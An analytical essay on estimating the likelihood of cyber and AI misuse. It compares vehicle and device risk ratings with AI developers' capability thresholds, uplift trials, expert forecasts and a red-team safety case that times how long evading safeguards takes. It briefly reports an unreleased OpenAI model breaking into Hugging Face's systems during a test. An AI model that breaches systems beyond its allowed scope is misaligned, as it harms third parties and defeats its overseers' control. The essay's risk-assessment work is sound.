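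In September 2026 the working party adopted an amendment clarifying the regulation's scope and matching guidance on modified vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Both go to a vote in March 2027. A wrong rating would have worse consequences under the exemption than under the sampling rule. In an ordinary assessment, a risk that a carmaker rates low still appears in the file, where an assessor may question it, but exempt equipment would appear only in a list, with the argument for leaving it out.

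### What a reviewer can find in the file

Suppose the carmaker submits its analysis of the telematics attack after the supplier has added the secret key. The table shows four versions of the file and what a competent reviewer could conclude from each.

| What the file contains | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| A rating of very low, with no scores or reasons | The carmaker has no visible method |
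| A total of 35 points, including 17 for six months' work, but testers completed the attack in three days | The rating contradicts the carmaker's own evidence |
| A total of 35 points, supported only by the supplier's statement that the key is secure | Nobody has tested the claim |
| A total of 35 points, supported by a proper evaluation, but there is a shortcut that nobody has found | Nothing appears to be wrong |

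A reviewer who reads carefully can notice the first three problems without being a better attacker than the carmaker's analysts. With FDA's links between threats, ratings and tests, a reviewer would find the second and third quickly. In the fourth case, the analysts have followed their method and supported the estimate, so only someone who finds the shortcut can show that the rating is wrong.

Most mistaken ratings that survive a review are probably less dramatic than the fourth case. An analyst has to choose between four weeks and five for the time an attack takes, or between restricted and confidential for the knowledge it requires, and either choice is defensible. A reviewer who disagrees has no measurement to settle the question. Several such choices in the same direction can still move the attack's rating from high to low.

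Reviewers could make such choices easier to see by asking for the rating that would result if each uncertain factor were one level easier for the attacker. For the original telematics attack, cutting the time from a month to a week raises the feasibility to medium. If the file showed this, the technical service would know that the attack deserves a test even though its rating is low.

Regulators could also compare ratings between companies. Annex 5 numbers each threat, so an authority that has approved cars from ten manufacturers could see how each rated the same one. If nine rated it medium and the tenth rated it very low, the tenth might have a better design or a more lenient analyst, and the authority could ask which. FDA could do the same with infusion pumps. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that every company had made.

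After approval, attackers and researchers can test the ratings in a way that reviewers can't. Carmakers have to include relevant new attacks in their reports to the authority, so if a researcher publishes a way to take over a car's telematics unit, the authority can compare that attack with the rating in the original file. UNECE requires carmakers to keep their approval documents for at least ten years after production ends, so the comparison should remain possible for much of the car's life. An authority that routinely made this comparison would gradually learn which manufacturers' estimates to trust, although most ratings will never have an attack to check them against.

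## How the likelihood of AI misuse is estimated now

An AI developer has even less information than a carmaker for judging how likely misuse is, because a carmaker rates attacks on one product, while a general-purpose model might help with many kinds of attack on targets the developer has never seen. The large AI developers mostly rate what a model enables people to do, much as carmakers using the vehicle standard rate how hard an attack is. Some researchers and forecasters instead estimate the probability of harm, and the EU has begun to ask developers for such estimates too.

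### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards. All three frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and must halt development of a Critical model until it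 has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates known weapons from new ones. The threshold for known weapons resembles OpenAI's High threshold. The threshold for new weapons concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it if the team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds, to develop and deploy a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

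Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one main threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with other available tools. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

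| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, a science degree | Obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Develop and deploy a new weapon without a leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
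| Google, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

The last column matters because uplift is measured relative to a baseline. With a fixed baseline such as 2021, all the help that AI has added since then counts towards the threshold. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, each increase might look harmless even as the total grew.

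The frameworks still let developers later compare a model's risk with a baseline that shifts as other models are released. When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, it can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it if it plays a major role in a decision. A developer that reasons this way could be right about its own model while the combined risk from all public models keeps rising.

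### Likelihood without numbers

None of these thresholds contains a numerical probability, but all three frameworks use the idea of likelihood.

OpenAI uses likelihood to justify its thresholds. Its framework describes the risk associated with the High threshold as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups. Once a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI also evaluates how likely severe harm would be with safeguards in place. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To start tracking a type of capability, however, OpenAI requires only a "plausible" causal pathway to such harm. That part of the framework is closer to Ladkin's "possibilistic" risk, which depends on what could happen and how bad it would be.

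Anthropic uses likelihood to decide whether safeguards are good enough. For known weapons, it recommends that any leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

The standard of "significantly more likely" could refer to the ratio between two probabilities or to the difference between them. Suppose a model triples the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a small group. This adds two in a million if the chance was one in a million, and two in a thousand if it was one in a thousand. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the difference is a thousand times larger in the second.

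The standard has also become more important to Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy matched each capability level with a set of required protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has based its recommendations on arguments for safety instead, because it cannot yet specify which tests or protections future models will need. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

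Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims about models acting against their developers' wishes in phrases such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which express probabilities but leave readers to guess the numbers.

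Google's threshold comes closest to requiring a calculation. Expected harm ordinarily means the severity of each outcome multiplied by its probability, so applying the threshold literally requires some estimate of probability. Google doesn't say how large the additional expected harm has to be. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, criticises the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

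Google also considers whether people are likely to attempt misuse, which neither exploitability nor attack feasibility covers. If there are few recorded attempts to misuse models at a given level, the safeguards for that level can be weaker. A low number could be misleading, though. Earlier models may have been of no use to people who wanted to misuse them, and those people could start trying once a model is good enough.

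### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cyber security in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and continued testing. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first time it had given a model that designation.

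The threshold depends on what the model can do, so OpenAI could reach this decision without estimating how many people would use Astra for an attack. OpenAI also followed a rule to act when it could not rule out the capability, much as a device maker assumes the worst case for a pump nobody has attacked yet.

OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, and the company now requires it for training its most capable models by trial and error, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

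Developers can also misjudge capability. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not running the monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rating capability avoids guesses about attackers' motives, but it still depends on measuring the model well. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework.

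### How an uplift study works

Many capability tests score a model's answers to questions or tasks. An uplift study instead measures how much the model helps a person. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model, and the other can use only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Both groups attempt the same task, and assessors who don't know which group each person was in score the results.

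The researchers can then express the uplift as a ratio or a difference:

uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

uplift difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% with it, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 5 percentage points. The ratio alone can exaggerate a small effect, since an increase from one success in a million to three in a million gives a ratio of 3.

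Random assignment makes the two groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference between them probably comes from the model. But researchers can't infer much from a study of novices about how the model would help an expert. If the control group uses a search engine that now includes AI answers, the study will understate the uplift over the tools of 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses. The result also depends on whether researchers test the model as sold, with its safeguards, or a version without them, which is closer to what someone who had stolen the model would have.

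The task is the hardest thing to choose, because researchers can't ask people to make a weapon. They use a written plan or a harmless laboratory exercise instead. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25% for those with only the internet and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4. Each group had at most about ten people. A better plan also may not lead to success in the laboratory, where people have to handle materials and notice when something has gone wrong.

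### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of practical biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was whether a person completed the core tasks that together made up a longer laboratory procedure.

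| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, and the internet group, which did not have them, did slightly better. But only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the group with models, which would mean that the models nearly doubled the success rate.

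On the individual tasks, however, the group with language models had more successes in four of the five. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants with the models also seemed to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a couple of months. It is weaker evidence about small effects, and about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Laboratory trials take months to run and analyse, so their results will usually apply to models that developers have already replaced.

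Even a perfect uplift study would supply only part of an estimate of harm. It measures how a model changes the success rate among volunteers who want to complete an exercise, but not how many people want to build a weapon.

### A model of AI-enabled cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, tries to estimate the other parts as well. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyber attacks, each for a particular combination of attacker, target and method. They divided every attack into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK, and estimated how AI changes four quantities. In simplified form:

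expected loss per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × loss per successful attack

The estimates depend on how well an AI system performs on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software for which companies have paid rewards. Human experts estimated what a given score would mean for each quantity, using the Delphi method, in which they see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which makes it practical to produce the very large number of estimates that nine detailed models need.

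Each answer includes a measure of uncertainty. Repeated random draws from the experts' ranges then give a range of possible losses. Barrett and colleagues found that AI increased risk across the models by making attacks more effective, faster or able to reach more targets, and that the main cause differed between models.

An invented example shows how the uncertainty grows. Each number in the table is the factor by which AI multiplies a quantity.

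| Quantity | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Attacks per attacker | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Probability of success | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Loss per successful attack | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss | 1.1 | 2.6 | 18 |

No single quantity more than triples, but the expected loss could rise by as little as 10% or as much as 18-fold. The random draws would usually give a narrower range, because four independent quantities are rarely all at their highest values together. The estimates may not be independent, though, because an expert who overrates AI will probably choose high values for all four.

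Unlike a capability threshold, this approach shows whether an increase in risk comes mostly from more people attacking or from a higher chance of success. A developer might concentrate on identifying and banning users if more people are attacking, but protecting the targets may do more good if attacks are more likely to succeed.

The link between benchmark scores and real attacks is the weakest part of these estimates. EPSS can be trained on a record of which vulnerabilities attackers exploited, but no comparable record connects Cybench scores with losses, so experts have to estimate the connection using their judgment. Simulating the experts with several language models doesn't solve this, because the models' agreement adds little evidence if they learned from the same texts. Also, once AI systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark, its score can't rise much further, so the risk model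 will no longer reflect improvements.

### What experts forecast for biology

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records on other questions to estimate the annual probability that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities and that governments and developers had taken certain precautions.

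| Situation | Median expert's annual probability | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% | Once in about 330 years |
| A language model matches a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | Once in about 67 years |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | Once in 250 years |

The first two rows differ by 1.2 percentage points a year. An event must cause at least 100,000 deaths to count, so this difference means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The third row suggests that the experts considered most of the increase preventable. Neither figure can be calculated from a capability threshold.

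These figures are medians, so they don't show how widely the experts' answers varied. A developer that based a decision on 1.5% would need to know whether the other answers were mostly between 1% and 2% or ranged from nearly zero to 20%. In the second case, there would be little agreement among the experts to rely on.

Nobody can check the estimates of epidemics within a useful time, because even if the true probability is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without one. The part of the survey that anyone could check was the experts' forecast of when AI would match the virologists, which most expected after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached that level in April 2025, at least five years earlier than most of the experts had expected.

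This error was about the pace of AI, which biosecurity experts may not follow closely, and it doesn't show that their estimates of biological risk were equally poor. But it does change which row applies, and their forecasts imply that the risk has already risen to 1.5% a year unless safeguards have reduced it.

Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason to doubt that figure. The forecasters assumed a model that does well on a written test of laboratory problems. In the trial, models that did well on such tests gave novices only a modest advantage in laboratory work. The forecast and the trial result could both be right if the added risk comes mainly from people who already have laboratory skills, whom the trial did not study.

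### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers "systemic risks", which include cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

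Developers that sign must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code gives examples of acceptable formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability unlikely, impact high |
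| Quantitative matrix | A percentage range for probability and a range of damage in euros |

A developer could therefore describe a biological attack as "unlikely" without giving a number. If it uses a single score such as "moderate", it doesn't have to show the probability and the severity separately.

The Code is about as flexible as UN Regulation 155, which lets each carmaker choose its own rating method. This is reasonable while nobody can produce the numbers reliably, but it makes developers' ratings difficult to compare. One developer's "unlikely" might mean one in ten and another's one in ten thousand. The Code could have required each developer to give a numerical range for each word it uses, as ISO's sample scale does for medical devices.

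The Code's test for whether a risk is acceptable relies more on capability. Developers must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what the model can do. They must also estimate probability, but including risk estimates in the tiers is optional.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

The Code's combination is similar to one that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much. In their example, a model may add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

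They consider risk thresholds more principled, because the public cares about harm, not a model's abilities. The same risk threshold can also apply to both biology and cyber security, whereas there is no obvious way to tell whether the capability threshold "enables novices to create known threats" is stricter than "finds flaws in well-protected systems". But risk is much harder to evaluate reliably than capability. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could inform these decisions more directly. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

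Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the annual probability of a catastrophic biological attack. (The figures are invented.) If the model doesn't change how many people try, then for small probabilities:

added probability = attempts per year × increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds

If experts expect one serious attempt every two years, the model can raise the chance of success by up to 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or one in 5,000. If they expect five attempts a year, the limit is one in 50,000. Capability thresholds are supposed to avoid guesses like the estimate of attempts, but here that estimate changes the threshold tenfold.

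The developer then has to turn the limit into something it can test. An uplift study with 153 people could miss an increase of several percentage points, so it can't detect an increase of one in 5,000. The developer would have to choose an easier, harmless task and judge how much improvement on it corresponds to the limit. The capability threshold would then depend on two uncertain estimates, and it could be wrong by a large factor even if the developer measured the model perfectly.

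Despite this, deriving the threshold has practical advantages over estimating the risk of each new model. The developer makes the uncertain estimates once, before it has a finished product that it wants to sell, and outsiders have time to criticise them. Testers then check whether each model can do a certain task, and two testers are more likely to agree on that than on its risk. If new evidence shows that attempts are more common than the experts thought, the developer knows which number to change and can recalculate the threshold.

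OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have adopted the last part of this recommendation. Their frameworks set limits for biological weapons, but the companies have not published a numerical threshold for how much risk they were prepared to accept when setting those limits.

### The probability inside a capability threshold

Critics can therefore object that capability thresholds still rely on unstated assumptions about probability. A developer that adds safeguards when a model can help novices, but not when it can help only a handful of experts, must believe that help for novices makes an attack more likely. It is using the number of people a model could enable as a rough substitute for the number who might attack.

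*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI's High threshold for biology leaves it unclear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a million people have the basic technical background and that one in 100,000 of them would try to carry out a biological attack in a given year. This gives ten attempts a year. If willing attackers are as likely as other novices to be among those the model enables, the results would be:

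| Share of novices the model enables | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | One in 1,000 years |
| 1% | One in 10 years |
| 100% | Ten a year |

All three models could fit the threshold as worded, although the number of attacks differs by a factor of 10,000. When OpenAI's staff evaluate a model, they have to decide what share is enough, and so they also decide, perhaps without realising it, how many attacks would justify safeguards.

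A defender of capability thresholds could reply that crossing one means the developer adds safeguards, not that the risk is unacceptable, so the developer can deliberately set the threshold low without estimating a precise probability. This works best when safeguards have few drawbacks. But they can block legitimate biologists, slow security researchers and use a lot of computing power, and each of these gives the developer a reason to set the threshold higher.

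The unstated probability matters more when experts' estimates fall on both sides of the risk a developer would accept. Suppose that limit is an added risk of one in 10,000 a year. If the estimates for a model range from one in 1,000 to one in 20, they differ by a factor of 50, but all are over the limit, so the developer needs safeguards whoever is right. If they range from one in a million to one in 100, some experts would release the model without safeguards and others would not. A capability threshold still gives a definite answer in that case, but the answer matches only some of the experts' views, and nobody outside the company can tell whose unless the developer has published the estimates behind the threshold.

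## Applying attack feasibility factors to the misuse of an AI capability

Attack potential, which the vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 uses to measure the effort an attack requires, could also measure how much easier an AI model makes an attack. This use is inferred from device and vehicle practice, and neither FDA nor the standard proposes it. The large AI developers describe their thresholds in words instead of points.

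Several researchers have proposed parts of the idea. The closest proposal is Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which describes a possible attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) scores the effort needed to use AI against a software vulnerability. Two other works score attacks on AI systems themselves, rather than attacks that use AI as a tool. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts ISO/SAE 21434 to attacks on AI assistants, and *FRAME* (2025) rates the feasibility of attacks on machine learning models.

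Zhang's attributes, which describe what an attacker has, can be compared with attack potential, which describes what an attack requires. Somebody can carry out an attack if they have at least as much of everything as it requires.

### What evidence would set each factor

A developer would score the same attack twice, once for an attacker with the tools available without the model and once for an attacker who also has the model:

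uplift in points = score without the model − score with the model

| Factor | Evidence about the AI system |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Trials that time people on the whole task, with and without the model |
| Specialist expertise | The least skilled group that succeeds with the model |
| Knowledge of the item | Whether the model can work out information that the target's owner keeps confidential |
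| Window of opportunity | Whether the model reduces the access an attacker needs to the target |
| Equipment | The computing power the attack needs, and any instruments, materials or facilities it still requires |

Saving time on an easy step of an attack hardly changes the elapsed time if a harder step takes up most of it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore look for bottlenecks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven typical patterns of attack. They then identified the stages that take attackers the most resources and tested how well AI performs them. Mehra and colleagues instead rate an attack by its easiest stage. They score four stages from 0 (little effort to use AI) to 3, and give the whole attack its lowest stage score. An attack therefore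 gets the most worrying score if AI can easily find victims, even if it can't help with anything else.

Saving an attacker time is also different from adding skill. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), one expert judged that a model would slightly shorten an attacker's preparation without adding skills, which the attacker probably already had. That would lower the points for time but not for expertise. To lower the expertise rating from expert to proficient, the developer would need a trial in which proficient people usually failed without the model and succeeded with it.

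Zhang separates skill with AI from knowledge of the harmful field because the two can differ widely in one person. A graduate microbiologist may know only how to type questions into a chatbot, while an AI engineer who can retrain a model may know no microbiology. An attack that needs both kinds of specialist would count as requiring "multiple experts" on the vehicle scale, even if the model speeds up each person's work.

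For knowledge of the item, the closest evidence to the telematics example comes from *GARAGE* (2026), which used language models to generate attack paths against vehicles. Commercial models reconstructed valid paths without direct information about the attacks, averaging a score of 59 out of 100. But checking whether a path would work still took experts and knowledge of how the maker had built the particular system. This supports keeping the 7 points for a confidential message format until someone shows that a model can recover the format.

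An attacker may also manage without the confidential information. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attacks on a lane-keeping system, only one of which needs confidential design data. The other has a similar physical effect but scores 13 fewer points, so its feasibility is rated high instead of low. An AI developer that tested only whether its model could recover confidential data would miss any help the model gave with attacks that don't need that data.

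AI seems least likely to change the window of opportunity. A model can't give an attacker physical access, although it could finish a task during a connection too brief for a person to do the same. AI changes the equipment an attacker needs more for attacks on software than for physical attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that considers cost and access to computers, restricted materials and laboratories when it judges misuse. A model may replace a software tool, but the attacker still has to obtain the materials.

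The developer also needs to state how much computing power its testers used. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can generate more text. A test that uses little computing power may therefore show what an amateur could do but underestimate what an organised group could do.

### Model access and safeguards

None of the five factors directly covers whether an attacker can use the model or how well its safeguards work. A developer could add a factor for each, but the thresholds of 14, 20 and 25 points are meant for the total of five factors, so attacks would be rated harder only because more factors were added up. *Invitation Is All You Need!* avoids this by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, including how much the victim has to do.

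It seems simpler to keep the five factors and record access and safeguards under them. Access can count as equipment, the time an attacker spends evading safeguards as elapsed time, and any special skill needed to evade them as expertise. The developer should still list these contributions separately, so readers can see what would happen if the safeguards failed.

The UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time experts needed to defeat a model's safeguards had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system tested remained vulnerable. Both times score 0 on the vehicle scale, which gives 0 to any time up to a day. The scale was designed for attacks that take weeks or months, so an AI developer would also need to report the time in hours.

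Scores based on effort also leave out the chance that somebody notices the attack. In tests by ud din and Ahmed, attacks with the same risk value triggered a vehicle's alarms at very different rates, and they propose adjusting the risk for detection. An AI developer has a similar reason to report detection separately, because banning an account and alerting the authorities after the third suspicious request may stop an attacker who had plenty of time left.

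### The telematics attack with AI help

Suppose a model lets a proficient attacker complete the telematics attack within a day. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a test of any model.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month, 4 | Up to a day, 0 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert, 6 | Proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Confidential, 7 | Confidential, 7 |
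| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 4 | Specialised, 4 |
| Total | 22, low | 15, medium |

The uplift is 7 points. With a severe impact, the risk value rises from 3 to 4 on the standard's example matrix.

Suppose the model has safeguards. If an attacker can evade them in an afternoon and still finish within a day, the total stays at 15. If evading them takes two weeks, elapsed time goes back to 4 points and the total rises to 19, which is still medium. These safeguards therefore reduce the uplift from 7 points to 3. No safeguard can raise the total above 22, because an attacker can always attack without the model.

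The same 7 points can have very different effects on the rating, depending on where the attack starts:

| Total without the model | Total with the model | Change in feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | None, stays very low |
| 31 | 24 | Very low to low |
| 26 | 19 | Very low to medium |
| 22 | 15 | Low to medium |
| 20 | 13 | Low to high |
| 12 | 5 | None, stays high |

A developer that published only the ratings would report no uplift for the attacks in the first and last rows. It could also miss a gradual change. Three successive models could each remove 5 points from an attack that started at 40, leaving it at 25, which is still rated very low. A fourth model that removed a single point would change the rating to low, and readers might attribute the whole increase in feasibility to that model.

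Developers should therefore publish the points along with the rating, and also the level of each factor, since the points have no common unit. A reader learns more from "from a month to a day, and from an expert to a proficient attacker" than from "7 points". Breier and Hou mention a study of attacks on machine learning models for automated driving, which concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort. The same may well be true of attacks that use machine learning models.

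### RAND's ratings by attacker capacity

The research organisation RAND (2024) has already rated attacks on AI companies by what different attackers can do. It studied how somebody might steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND listed 38 ways to attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defined five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. After interviewing 32 experts, it scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each level of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the upper two.

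This format would suit AI misuse. A developer could report that a model makes an attack feasible for a small criminal group but not for an individual, which is easier to act on than a total of 15 points. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the techniques behind AI models and covers 44 ways to attack. It describes the protection a given secret needs against a given attacker, and leaves each organisation to decide which secrets are worth protecting.

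RAND's scores, however, represent roughly how likely one operation is to succeed, which depends on the effort required and on whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. A score could therefore fall because attackers had become more cautious, with no change in the difficulty of the attack.

Ranking attackers on a single scale also assumes that each level can do everything the levels below it can, which might not be true for misuse. One of Zhang's example profiles is a lone graduate researcher who has advanced training, months of time and access to a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and little skill with AI. This person is more capable in biology than a criminal gang but has less money. Comparing attackers and attacks factor by factor avoids the need to decide which attacker is more capable overall.

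RAND's experts disagreed more about the two most capable levels of attacker than about the others. Ratings of AI misuse would probably also be less consistent for highly capable attackers, because developers can recruit novices for a trial but not a foreign intelligence service.

### A safety case based on the time to evade safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) goes further and converts attackers' effort into expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm.

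Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. The developer then pays people, called a red team, to try to evade the safeguards and get the assistant to answer the requests. It records how long each person takes. The developer doesn't ban their accounts, so it adds a separate team's estimate of how long a ban would have delayed them.

The developer uses these times to work out how much longer an attempt would take:

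time with safeguards = requests needed ÷ requests per day + time spent evading safeguards

In a hypothetical example, an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and makes 10 a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the total is 60. On the vehicle scale, the score for elapsed time would rise from 4 points to 17.

Clymer and colleagues then ask how many people would keep going for that long. In simplified form:

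expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

Suppose there are five attempts a year, and somebody who gets all the answers has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If getting the answers without safeguards takes 20 days and 60% of the people who try would persist that long, the expected harm is 5 × 0.6 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or $60 million a year. If safeguards increase the time to 60 days and only 10% would persist that long, the expected harm falls to $10 million a year. To find the assistant's contribution, the developer subtracts the harm it would expect if it didn't release the assistant.

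The red team can measure the 40 days that the safeguards add, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long people would persist. If there were 50 attempts a year instead of five, both harm figures would be ten times as high, but the safeguards would still add 40 days and prevent five sixths of the harm. The evidence about effort is therefore useful even to somebody who rejects the estimated number of attempts.

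Clymer and colleagues also plan for the possibility that safeguards weaken. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer commits to fixing a problem within a month of seeing risk rise towards its limit. In one simulation, attackers suddenly gained a method that defeated all the safeguards, but risk took three months to pass the limit because each attempt was slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would not work for an attack that takes a few days, and they call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

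### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

A threat analysis for a car covers one function, such as braking. A general-purpose model could contribute to too many attacks for a developer to list and score every path. The developer could instead score a sample, like Rodriguez and colleagues' seven patterns, and rate each group by its easiest path. Clymer and colleagues suggest including harmful tasks that closely resemble legitimate ones, where safeguards are likely to be weakest. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This is a reasonable way to choose a sample, but it can still miss kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

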